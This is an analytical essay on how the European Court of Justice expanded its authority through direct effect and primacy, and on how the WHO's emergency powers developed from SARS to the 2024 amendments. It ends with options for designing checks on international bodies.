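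The court's best argument is from the wording of Article 12, since a judge can apply a plain ban without making policy. But a state's duty does not automatically give an importer a right, and a mention of "peoples" in a preamble is thin evidence that the signatories meant to create one. The judges also observed that individuals who defend their rights provide "an effective supervision" of governments. That is a good reason to want direct effect, but it is little evidence that anyone had agreed to it.

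Drawing on archival research, the historian Morten Rasmussen concludes in *Revolutionizing European law* that neither the treaties nor earlier case law can fully account for the judgment, and calls it "a genuine revolution", prompted by the Commission's legal service. The judgment's record of the arguments fits this account, since the Commission had asked for more than the judges granted, including a rule that Community law should prevail over national laws passed later.

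### Costa and Simmenthal: precedence over national law

The ECJ adopted that rule seventeen months later. Italy had nationalized its electricity industry in December 1962. Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the affected companies, disputed an electricity bill from the new state utility, ENEL, and argued before a minor court in Milan that the nationalization law broke the treaty. Italy's Constitutional Court had ruled in March 1964 that the treaty ranked as an ordinary statute, so a later statute prevailed over it. The Italian government told the ECJ that the Milan judge had to apply Italian law and that the question he had referred was "absolutely inadmissible".

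In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964), the European Court of Justice held that the treaty had created "its own legal system", which national courts were bound to apply. It gave three main reasons. First, treaty obligations would be merely contingent if each parliament could cancel them by statute. Second, the treaty contains special procedures for states that want an exemption, and these would be pointless if a state could exempt itself. Third, Article 189 makes regulations directly applicable, which would be meaningless if a statute could nullify them.

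The first of these arguments is the strongest. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Costa v Enel judgment* (2024) summarizes it as a concern for uniformity, because any state could otherwise exempt itself from a treaty rule by passing a domestic law. But the same is true of every treaty, and international law ordinarily holds the state responsible for the breach while the statute stays in force. The argument from Article 189 is weaker still. Costa's case involved no regulation, and a rule that applies directly, as any statute does, can still give way to a later one.

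Italy lost almost nothing in the judgment. The ECJ found that two of the four articles Costa relied on gave individuals no rights. The third allowed nationalization as long as foreigners were treated no worse than Italians, and the ECJ left the fourth for the Milan court to apply. To object to the doctrine, the Italian government would have had to object to a judgment that largely favored it.

The ECJ formally stayed within the limits of Article 177 in both cases, but it gained room by rephrasing the questions. The Dutch court's second question was whether the 8 per cent rate was unlawful. The judges replied that they had no jurisdiction over this, then answered what they called the question's real meaning. In *Costa* they claimed a general power to extract questions of interpretation from an "imperfectly formulated" request. Such an answer can leave the national judge very little to decide.

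*Simmenthal* (1978) settled which national judges held the new power. Italy had charged a meat importer for health inspections under a 1970 law, and the ECJ had already found such charges incompatible with Community law. By then Italy's Constitutional Court accepted that Community law should prevail, but it required judges to refer any conflicting statute to it and wait for its ruling. According to the judgment, as published by CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European integration, Italy argued that a single ruling by the Constitutional Court removes a bad law for everybody, whereas individual judges might reach inconsistent results and leave the law in force.

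The argument was sensible, but the ECJ rejected it. It ruled that every national court must itself set aside a statute that conflicted with Community law, without waiting for another body to act, because even a temporary obstacle impaired Community law. This gave local magistrates a power that the Italian constitution reserved for the Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court had struck down the Italian charges three months earlier, so the case no longer needed an answer, but the ECJ gave one because nobody had withdrawn the question.

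The last step came in 1987 in *Foto-Frost*, a case about binoculars imported from East Germany. Article 177 let lower courts choose whether to refer a question, which suggested that they could also answer it themselves. The ECJ held that they may find a Community act valid but not invalid, so a national judge who thinks the Community has exceeded its powers must ask the ECJ. The political scientist Alec Stone Sweet calls the whole development the "constitutionalization of the EU" in *The European Court of Justice and the judicialization of EU governance* (2010).

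Building on these rulings, the ECJ held in a Romanian case that a judge need not follow a decision of the national constitutional court that infringes EU law, as Baldari (2024) reports in *EU Court*. A state may also have to pay damages when its highest court breaks EU law, and the Court of Justice of the EU's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) explains how a court's failure to refer a question to the ECJ affects that liability. In a Portuguese case, the supreme court had refused in 2009 to ask the ECJ about the rights of airline workers dismissed in 1993, and the ECJ indicated that this breach was probably serious enough for damages. A Romanian farmer who had been refused farm aid could not claim damages, because the rules at issue protected the EU's budget and gave him no rights.

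### Why governments did not reverse the rulings

National judges played a large part in establishing that Community law takes precedence over ordinary national statutes. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted this in 1971 and France's highest civil court did so in 1975, but the French supreme administrative court resisted until 1989. Once a country's own judges applied the doctrine, its government could get rid of it only by changing its constitution, defying its courts or amending the treaty.

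A treaty amendment needs the agreement of every member government and then ratification in every member state, so the other members cannot use one to overturn a ruling that suits even a single member. Before 1957 this rule would have protected states against new obligations, and after 1963 it also protected the ECJ's interpretation of the obligations they already had.

Governments did once limit the effect of an ECJ ruling, when all of them faced the cost. In 1990 the court ruled in *Barber* that men and women must have equal occupational pensions, but it was unclear how many past years the ruling covered. The member states attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 that limited claims for past years but kept the principle of equal pensions. When Britain proposed wider curbs on the court in the treaty negotiations of 1996 and 1997, the other governments did not take them up.

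A ruling on ordinary EU legislation is easier to undo, because governments can often change the legislation by a qualified majority, a weighted vote that no single member can block. But the Commission usually has to propose the change.

Some governments also saw little to reverse. Two weeks after *Simmenthal*, a member of the British Parliament asked the Attorney General about the ruling. The Attorney General had read only a newspaper summary, but he replied that the principle "appears to accord with my understanding" of Community law (Hansard, 1978).

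### Four explanations

Scholars agree on most of these facts but disagree about which of them mattered. In 1991 the legal scholar Joseph Weiler argued that governments tolerated the court's doctrines because they controlled new legislation. While the ECJ was closing off legal escape from Community law, governments were in practice letting each member veto laws that touched its important interests, following a French boycott in 1965. A government could accept strict enforcement of rules it had approved. This explains the timing well, but the doctrines survived the spread of majority voting after 1987.

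In 1993, Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli examined who gained from the ECJ's growing authority. Companies won cases, lawyers got a new field, and lower-court judges got the power to review statutes, so all of them had reasons to send cases to the ECJ. The court also presented its decisions as technical law, which made political objections look improper. Their account explains why cases kept coming better than it explains why supreme courts, which lost authority, went along.

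Alter argues that they often did not at first. Lower courts referred cases to the ECJ to escape the control of higher courts, which then had to choose between accepting the doctrine and watching it develop without them. She argues that politicians thought about the next election and cared about the consequences of a particular judgment, so the ECJ could establish a principle in a case that had little effect on them, much as it did in *Costa*.

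The political scientist Geoffrey Garrett doubts that governments had lost control. In his account, they wanted a common market, needed somebody to identify cheating, and accepted rulings that served this purpose. The ECJ, in turn, avoided decisions that the most powerful members would defy. But almost any outcome can be made to fit this account. When the ECJ ruled against German restrictions on foreign liqueurs and beer, for example, Garrett could reply that German exporters gained more from open markets than brewers lost.

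Alter's account is the most useful to a drafter because it concerns which courts can refer questions to the ECJ, and a drafter can decide that. The founders let every court in every member state refer questions. If they had let only supreme courts do so, far fewer judges would have had a reason to side with the ECJ.

### Does the threat of being overruled move the judges?

*Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla, 2008) tests Garrett's claim on the ECJ's answers to some 3,176 legal questions from 1987 to 1997. The researchers measured what governments wanted by the observations they submitted to the Court, as the Dutch and German governments did in *Van Gend en Loos*. When many governments took one side, they were more likely to change the law or refuse to comply if the Court ruled against them. The paper focuses on these "threats of noncompliance and legislative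 override" (abstract, EconPapers). They found that governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on the rulings.

Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalysed the same data in 2012 and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that the threat of override was not credible, because governments so rarely had the votes to carry it out. They also argued that non-compliance led to more lawsuits, and therefore more rulings, rather than paralysing the system. When governments did act against a controversial ruling, the ECJ kept ruling the same way. They reported that, in a direct comparison, the theory that the Commission and private litigants drive integration beat the theory that governments do "in a landslide". Carrubba and his colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal and stood by their result.

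Part of the dispute is about what kind of body the ECJ is. Stone Sweet and Brunell see it as a "Trustee court, rather than a simple Agent", with power to determine the scope of its own authority, according to *Stone Sweet & Brunell* (2012), International Law Reporter's notice of a companion paper. A trustee acts for a beneficiary's good without taking the beneficiary's instructions, so one would not expect such a court to follow government briefs.

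The data cannot settle this completely, because a government's brief contains legal arguments as well as a political signal, and a strong argument may both attract several governments and persuade the judges. Later studies support a middle position. Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin found in 2016 that the ECJ responds to governments' views, and more so when a qualified majority could overrule it than when that would require unanimity. *Tending the bar*, a study of how the ECJ assigns cases to its judges, cites both this result and the 2008 one as evidence that even a highly independent court moderates its rulings. The pattern makes sense because judges have little reason to worry about being overruled when that needs every government's consent, as it did for the founding doctrines, which all rested on the treaty itself.

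### The counter-claim of the national courts

National constitutional courts were better placed to resist. Germany's began to do so in 1974 with *Solange I* (German for "as long as"). The court ruled that it would check Community law against the rights in the German constitution as long as the Community had no adequate catalogue of fundamental rights. The ECJ had already started to protect fundamental rights as unwritten principles, and it extended this protection in the following years. In *Solange II* (1986), the German court said it would not use its power of review as long as that protection lasted.

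The Maastricht decision of 1993 moved the dispute from rights to powers. The German court allowed Germany to ratify the Maastricht Treaty but described the member states as "Masters of the Treaties". It held that the EU had only the powers they had given it, that acts beyond those powers (ultra vires) would not bind German authorities, and that it would itself review whether EU acts exceeded them. In 2010 it limited this review, undertaking to declare an EU act ultra vires only if the excess was obvious and significantly shifted power away from the states, and only after the ECJ had had a chance to rule. The Czech Constitutional Court was the first national court to declare an EU act ultra vires, in a 2012 dispute over Slovak pensions.

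In 2015 the ECB began buying public bonds to raise inflation, and by May 2020 it had bought more than two trillion euros' worth. Germany's constitutional court doubted that this was still monetary policy and asked the ECJ, which approved the programme in 2018. On 5 May 2020 the German judges, by seven votes to one, called the ECJ's reasoning "simply not comprehensible". They said the ECJ had hardly examined whether the programme's economic side effects, for savers and house prices among others, were in proportion to its aim. They therefore held that the ECJ's judgment was ultra vires and did not bind Germany. The German central bank would have to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB showed that the purchases were proportionate.

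*The Ultra Vires Ruling* (2020) describes the number of reactions to the judgment within four months as "stunning" and most of them as critical. The judgment had little practical effect. The ECB supplied documents on its reasoning, the German government and parliament declared themselves satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed two applicants' requests for an order to enforce the judgment (*Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution*, 2021). The Commission began proceedings against Germany and dropped them in December 2021, after the government had affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to avoid a repetition.

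The German court has since repeatedly rejected challenges of this kind. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints challenging the Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision* (2022) reports that it rejected complaints against the EU's borrowing for pandemic recovery. *German Constitutional Court's position on inadmissibility declarations regarding ICSID arbitration*, a note by the law firm Hengeler Mueller, reports that the court also found that the ECJ had stayed within its powers when it stopped investors from one EU state from taking another EU state to arbitration. In November 2026 the court dismissed two challenges to the ECB's pandemic bond purchases. Its *Inadmissible challenges to the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP)* (2026) explains that anyone who alleges an ultra vires act must now engage with the reasoned view of the German government and parliament,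 if they have examined the measure. This requirement gives considerable weight to the opinion of the principals, who may be content with the excess.

Poland used the same doctrine for a different purpose. From 2015 a government led by the Law and Justice party (PiS) reorganized the courts, and the ECJ ruled that Polish judges could review whether other judges had been lawfully appointed. In July and October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared that the EU treaties, as the ECJ interpreted them, violated the Polish constitution. The Polish government had requested the October ruling, whereas the German challenge came from private complainants against a programme that their government supported.

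The ECJ replied on 18 December 2025 with a judgment that applies well beyond Poland. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Rule of law* (2025), national courts "cannot unilaterally determine the scope and limits" of EU powers. They may raise doubts, including about the ECJ's own case law, only by referring a question to the ECJ. The judges also found that the Polish tribunal was not an independent court, because of irregularities in the appointment of three members and its president.

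Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) makes the bluntest criticism, that the ECJ gave itself a power "not provided for in any Treaty" to determine the limits of its own authority. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025) reports that a former PiS prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation". From the other side, Jaraczewski and Pech (2026), in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, ask whether the ECJ made a category error by taking the Polish tribunal's output seriously. Their point has some force, since the tribunal is the weakest opponent the ECJ could have chosen for a ruling that also applies to Germany's constitutional court.

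A ruling by the European Court of Justice does not guarantee compliance. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reports that the Polish tribunal was still largely unchanged at the start of 2026, that the new government ignored its decisions, and that a president close to PiS could veto reforms.

Several rulings of 2026 point the same way. In one against Hungary, the ECJ held for the first time that a state can breach the EU's founding values, and not only particular laws. Only serious and systemic violations count as such a breach. *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), published by the Swedish institute SIEPS, praises this high threshold for preserving national sovereignty. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, presents a second Hungarian case, about foreigners whom Hungary treats as security threats without telling them why, as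 the latest reinforcement of the primacy of EU law over national law. The ECJ decided a Bulgarian case on primacy without an Advocate General's opinion, which suggests that it considered the question neither new nor difficult. EU Law Analysis (2026) counters that in Bulgaria the rank of EU law is "far from being conclusively determined".

### Was the growth an excess at all?

In the ECJ's defence, the governments told it to interpret an incomplete treaty and obliged their highest courts to refer questions to it, and someone had to decide what Article 12 meant for an importer. It was already a rule that a state may not plead its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The ECJ added the practical consequence that national judges should act on that rule.

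The governments' later conduct also supports the defence. Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, nine years after *Costa*, and every later member joined on the same terms. The Maastricht Treaty gave the ECJ power to fine states that ignored its judgments. The same treaty kept the court out of foreign policy, so governments could exclude it when they wanted to. In 2007 they attached a declaration to the Treaty of Lisbon recalling that EU law has primacy under the ECJ's settled case law.

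Against this, half of the original members told the ECJ in 1962 that they had not agreed to it. The members' later silence is weak evidence of consent, because a single satisfied member could block a reversal. The 2007 declaration is not binding, and it replaced a binding clause in the constitutional treaty, which French and Dutch voters had rejected. EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law*, the EU's own summary, still acknowledges that primacy is not in the treaty.

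The doctrines of direct effect and precedence over ordinary statutes probably went beyond what the signatories of 1957 intended. But the member states have since clearly approved them by signing new treaties with knowledge of the doctrines, so they can hardly be called slack today. Every state that held a veto agreed, which was not the case when eleven states discarded Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation.

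The ECJ's claim to be the only judge of the EU's limits has weaker support. Articles 173 and 219 support it against national courts that would strike down acts of the Commission or the Council, but they do not cover an error by the ECJ itself. *Costa* had already been decided when Poland joined in 2004, which undermines the Polish tribunal's complaint. But every government that signed a treaty after 1993 also knew of the German reservation, and none of them made Germany withdraw it. The members have never agreed on this point, and each side can cite its own founding text.

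### Options for a drafter

The simplest choice is to let the body judge its own powers. It knows its work and can settle questions about them at once, but it will tend to resolve doubts in its own favour, as Madison did for the Philadelphia Convention. This arrangement is tolerable for a body that only gives advice.

A separate court can correct the executive. In 2000 the ECJ annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because the EU lacked the power to adopt it, and the legislature passed a narrower one. Such annulments are rare, however, and a court of this kind is biased toward expanding the organization's powers because its own jurisdiction grows with them. No one reviews its rulings. The same problem arose in the World Trade Organization, where the United States complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its mandate.

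Member states' courts have no stake in the organization's growth. Their objections can also improve the organization, as *Solange I* probably improved its protection of fundamental rights. But these courts answer to 27 constitutions, so the same act could be lawful in Austria and void in Poland. And a government that controls its constitutional court can order a ruling that frees it from an obligation, which is close to what happened in Poland.

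A mixed panel, which nobody has tried, would combine the two. After the German ruling of 2020, Weiler and the lawyer Daniel Sarmiento proposed that a special chamber hear appeals in disputes over EU powers. It would have six ECJ judges and six judges from national high courts, with the ECJ's president in the chair. National judges might accept a defeat if their colleagues had helped decide the case. But the president would decide the case if the other judges split evenly, and member states would have to agree on whose judges are independent enough to sit.

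Governments can also keep the final decision on a body's limits for themselves. The North American Free Trade Agreement let its three trade ministers issue interpretations that bound arbitrators, and in 2001 they used this power to narrow a clause on the treatment of investors. Agreement was easy among three members. In a larger organization, a unanimity rule would leave the council unable to act, while a simple majority could approve any overreach it liked at the minority's expense. The euro crisis showed that most governments may welcome a body's new powers.

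The best combination seems to be a separate court whose interpretations a large majority of members, perhaps three-quarters, can correct for future cases only. The parties to a decided case would keep their judgment, so governments could not use the procedure to escape a lawsuit. A single member could no longer block a correction. Members' national courts could ask the court, with reasons, to reconsider a ruling on its powers, but they would have to accept the answer. The arrangement would lose some credibility, because investors and weaker members would know that three-quarters of the governments could change the rules.

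Drafters can also leave the court less to decide. The founders could have said in Article 12 whether importers may rely on it, and in Article 189 whether Community law prevails over a later national statute. If they had answered no to both, the ECJ would have had great difficulty deciding *Van Gend en Loos* and *Costa* as it did.

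## Writing emergency powers: the World Health Organization

The European Court of Justice extended its authority over decades, through individual lawsuits, but an organization facing an emergency may have to decide within days whether it has the power to act. Its members may first learn of the decision from the news. The WHO faced this situation during the 2003 SARS epidemic. Its members later wrote most of what it had done into law, and they have argued ever since about whether they gave it too much power or too little.

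### The old regulations and SARS

The WHO's constitution allows its assembly of member states, the World Health Assembly, to adopt regulations against the international spread of disease, which bind member states that do not opt out. The Assembly used this power in 1951 to replace older sanitary treaties with a single set of regulations, which it renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969. The 1969 version covered six diseases, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a notice from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. By 1981, amendments had cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague.

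Under these rules the WHO could issue recommendations only after a state had reported an outbreak. Governments that feared for their trade or prestige often reported nothing. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) points out that this gave them a veto in practice. In 1995 the Assembly asked for broader rules. The WHO's staff proposed to cover every "public health emergency of international concern", but negotiators could not agree on how to write rules for diseases nobody had yet seen.

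SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002 and reached some 32 countries within months. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO learned of it from unofficial sources. In March 2003 it issued a global alert, and its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called SARS a "worldwide health threat". From April it advised travellers to postpone trips to the worst-affected places, including Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto. For the first time, it also publicly criticized governments, especially China's. No rule authorized the travel warnings. The governments concerned protested, but they hurried to meet the WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings.

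Scholars disagree about how far this exceeded the mandate, with some calling it a narrow transgression and others a major case of agency slack. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a specialist in global health politics, has argued that the WHO's constitution may have justified the response if read in light of its purpose. The constitution does allow "all necessary action" towards better health, and a warning about an infectious disease is much closer to the WHO's work than the question about nuclear weapons that the International Court of Justice declined to answer in 1996. But the members had negotiated regulations that allowed such warnings only for listed diseases and after a state's report. Those limits would have had little point if the constitution's general words overrode them, so the travel warnings probably went beyond the mandate.

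The members approved quickly. In May 2003, while the epidemic was still under way, the Assembly asked the Director-General to use unofficial reports and to alert other countries to threats after informing the government concerned. Two years later it adopted new regulations that also authorized travel recommendations. The members knew what they were approving and had the power to authorize it, so their ratification cured the excess more completely than the American states' approval cured the breach of Article XIII. Approval also came easily because the WHO had helped to end the epidemic with fewer than 1,000 deaths. The members might have judged the same warnings differently if SARS had turned out to be harmless.

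### Who declares an emergency, and what follows

The Assembly adopted the new regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. They cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause. Governments must report such events within 24 hours of assessing them. The WHO may follow up unofficial reports, but it must first try to confirm them with the government concerned.

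A public health emergency of international concern is an "extraordinary event" that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides whether an event fits this definition:

1. If the Director-General thinks that there is an emergency, he or she consults the government of the country where it is happening.
2. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of experts what to recommend.
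3. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency at all.
4. The government may put its case to the committee but may not have the meeting postponed.
5. The Director-General makes the final decision and informs all states of it, together with the committee's views.

The Director-General also picks the committee's members from a roster, decides how long they serve and gives them their agenda. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. Besides the committee's advice, the Director-General must consider the government's information, a decision chart annexed to the regulations, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health, travel and trade.

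After a declaration, the Director-General can issue temporary recommendations, such as screening departing passengers at airports. These lapse after three months. The Director-General may extend them for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second annual Assembly after the declaration. The emergency itself has no time limit and continues until the Director-General finds that the event no longer fits the definition.

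The polio emergency shows how little the limit on recommendations can achieve. The WHO declared it in May 2014 and was still extending its recommendations in late 2025, each time after finding that the emergency continued. The text appears to count the limit from the original declaration, but if each new finding restarts the count, the limit does not restrain the WHO.

The regulations define temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice". Under Article 43, a state may take stricter measures if it has scientific grounds for them and no milder alternative would protect people as well. If the measures seriously disrupt travel, the state must inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. The WHO may then ask the state to reconsider, but cannot overrule it. Governments are bound to report outbreaks, answer the WHO's questions and maintain the capacity to detect disease, but the regulations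 contain no penalty for failing to do so.

A declaration can still have legal effects inside a country. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) describes how governments cited the COVID-19 declaration in emergency decrees and national courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful.

### Nine declarations

Eleven outbreaks tested the regulations between 2009 and 2024, and eight of them led to a declaration. A ninth declaration followed in 2026.

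| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | Overreaction, and advisers whose names were secret |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force in late 2025 | Temporary measures without an end |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | Months late |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | Ended too soon, in some experts' view |
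| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | Late, after the committee had advised against it three times |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | Slightly late, and many governments did not react |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | Made against the view of most committee members |
| Mpox, a new strain | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Vaccines reached Africa slowly |
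| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 17 May 2026 | Still in force in late November 2026 | Made before the committee had met |

The dispute over H1N1 was more about the WHO's influenza alert scale than about its emergency declaration. The scale was set out in the WHO's planning guidance, not in the regulations. On 11 June 2009 the WHO raised the alert to the top of the scale and announced a pandemic. Its website had previously described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, the WHO removed this criterion in early May without public discussion, so that worldwide spread was enough.

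Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine in the event of a pandemic. The WHO's alert directly triggered eleven of these contracts, and the governments had to buy large quantities that they never used. The WHO had also kept every committee member's name secret except the chair's, to shield them from outside influence. When it published the names in August 2010, many of the members had close ties to drug companies that had profited. A review committee found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the decisions, and it thought the new definition matched what the WHO had always meant. But it criticized the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest.

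The charge of overreaction is only partly fair. A study led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that H1N1 killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. That toll is comparable to seasonal influenza's, but most of the dead were under 65, and nobody could have known the total in June 2009. The complaint about procedure is stronger. The regulations set out steps for declaring an emergency, but the word that triggered the contracts came from guidance that WHO staff could rewrite on their own.

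In 2014 the WHO waited too long to declare an emergency over Ebola. Guinea reported the outbreak in March, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. By the time the WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, nearly a thousand people had died, and more than 11,000 eventually did. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried about antagonizing the affected governments and damaging their economies. The criticism over H1N1 may also have made them cautious, though that is hard to prove.

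With COVID-19 the delay was about a week. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided, so the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until it agreed on 30 January. An independent panel requested by the WHO's members concluded in 2021 that he could have declared the emergency by 22 January. The panel also found that many governments wasted all of February. They reacted in March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the regulations. By then, many governments had restricted travel against the WHO's advice.

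The mpox declaration was the first that a Director-General made against the view of most of the committee. In July 2022 nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. The opponents pointed out that few patients died and that most cases outside Africa were among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatize. Supporters wanted to stop the virus from establishing itself in new countries. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, as the regulations allowed, and the WHO published both sets of reasons. Cases fell over the following months, but it is hard to tell how much the declaration contributed.

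### Ebola in 2026

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda without first convening a committee. No Director-General had done this before, as he noted in remarks that the WHO (2026) published three days later. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, but there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak, and two patients in Uganda's capital had no apparent link to each other. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus.

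The text of the regulations largely supports him. He had consulted both governments, and when the Director-General and the affected state agree that there is an emergency, Article 12 has the committee advise on recommendations, not on whether there is one. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" in deciding whether there is an emergency. The two passages are consistent if the list covers only advice that exists. A drafter should not leave this to interpretation, because it determines whether one person can declare an emergency alone.

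The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. According to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the temporary recommendations followed on 22 May. For the five days before that, states had only the provisional advice he had attached to the declaration. Haste caused one small error. The WHO reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa that further testing ruled out, and it corrected its statement the same day.

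Acting quickly did not contain the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 2 December. Only the West African epidemic has been larger. The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, and health workers have been kept from patients by fighting and have followed up too few of the people exposed to the virus. Uganda did much better and had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

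Several governments ignored the recommendations, which advised against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries. The United States barred travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for ninety days. An article on Völkerrechtsblog argues that such blanket bans are hard to reconcile with Article 43, since studies of earlier outbreaks found that travel restrictions delay the spread of a disease rather than prevent it. It adds that bans also discourage the next government from reporting an outbreak. The 2003 travel warnings had put pressure on states that hid a disease, whereas in 2026 other states imposed the bans themselves, and these affected governments that had cooperated.

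### Too strong or too weak?

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue that the history of these powers shows a danger they call the "emergency trap". In a crisis, an organization takes exceptional steps, and if these seem to work, its members make them permanent. The organization can then more easily present the next problem as an emergency, and it has an incentive to do so because emergencies increase its authority. Their main example is the path from SARS through the 2005 regulations to H1N1. National governments face the same temptation, but parliaments, courts and the press watch them more closely than anyone watches an international organization.

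Later events fit the first part of this account better than the second. The members made the SARS powers permanent, but the WHO has not declared emergencies freely since then. Its committee on MERS, another respiratory disease, met ten times from 2013 to 2015 without advising a declaration. An emergency brings the WHO attention and authority, but reduces trade and tourism in the affected country, whose cooperation the WHO needs. In 2014, concern about affected countries' economies and cooperation seems to have outweighed any institutional interest in declaring an emergency.

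They would put one body in charge of deciding whether an emergency exists and another in charge of the measures, so that no body can trigger its own powers. A committee of member states could decide whether there is an emergency. They would also limit the permitted measures in advance and have an assembly or a legal panel review the decisions afterwards. Kamradt-Scott considers the Director-General's duty to consult the affected state and the Emergency Committee a significant check already. The mpox decision of 2022 supports Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's view that this check is very weak, since the Director-General can overrule both. But a committee of member states might have acted even more slowly on Ebola in 2014 than the WHO's staff did, because the affected states would have lobbied its members.

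Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer, took the opposite view in *The WHO—Destined to Fail?* (2020). He argued that the WHO is too weak because its design assumes that governments share the same goal and need only technical help to coordinate. In a pandemic their interests conflict. An organization that can only inform and advise cannot stop a government from hiding an outbreak to protect its trade or keeping vaccines for its own citizens.

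The regulations support his point about access to information. If a government refuses the WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak, the WHO cannot send a team. Article 10 provides only that, if the risk is great enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the government's views into account.

The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different powers. A single official can declare an emergency with few checks, but has almost no means of making governments respond. An organization with these powers may even come to rely on raising alarm, because it has no other strong tool.

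Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, traces the difficulty to the kind of organization that the WHO is. Governments defer to it because of its scientific expertise, but whether to declare an emergency is partly a political decision, which somebody has to make before the evidence is complete. The result can be a decision that neither science nor politics justifies, and Heath finds examples in the responses to both swine flu and Ebola. He proposes three principles for designing emergency procedures:

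- Managed decentralization, which spreads decisions among several levels or bodies but keeps a centre to coordinate them.
- Epistemic openness, which brings in knowledge from outside the official circle of experts.
- Forced dissent, which makes sure that the people deciding hear a case against the prevailing view.

The record offers some support for all of them. In August 2024 the African Union's health agency declared a continental mpox emergency a day before the WHO declared a global one, so a delay by the WHO would have mattered less. In June 2014 Médecins Sans Frontières knew what the WHO needed to know, but had no formal way to put a declaration on the WHO's agenda. Because the WHO published both sides' reasons in 2022, outsiders could judge Tedros's decision on mpox. Secrecy had made that kind of scrutiny very difficult in 2009.

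### The amendments of 2024

In January 2022 the United States, which opposed a new pandemic treaty, proposed a package of amendments to the regulations instead. That May the Assembly agreed only to shorten the deadlines for future amendments. Governments then submitted more than 300 further proposals, and on 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus.

The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

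1. It has spread widely in several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, fair and closer international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as an ordinary emergency and gains no power to command anyone. But the change puts severity back into the definition of a pandemic, and WHO staff can no longer edit that definition because it is now in a text that only the Assembly can amend. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the level of an emergency, so the Director-General still has no formal way to signal a serious but uncertain threat.

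The amended regulations also require the Director-General to tell states who sat on the committee, which addresses one of the complaints of 2009. A new committee of member states will help countries carry out the regulations, but it cannot enforce them. The NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore (2024) thought the amendments could gradually improve countries' capacity to deal with outbreaks.

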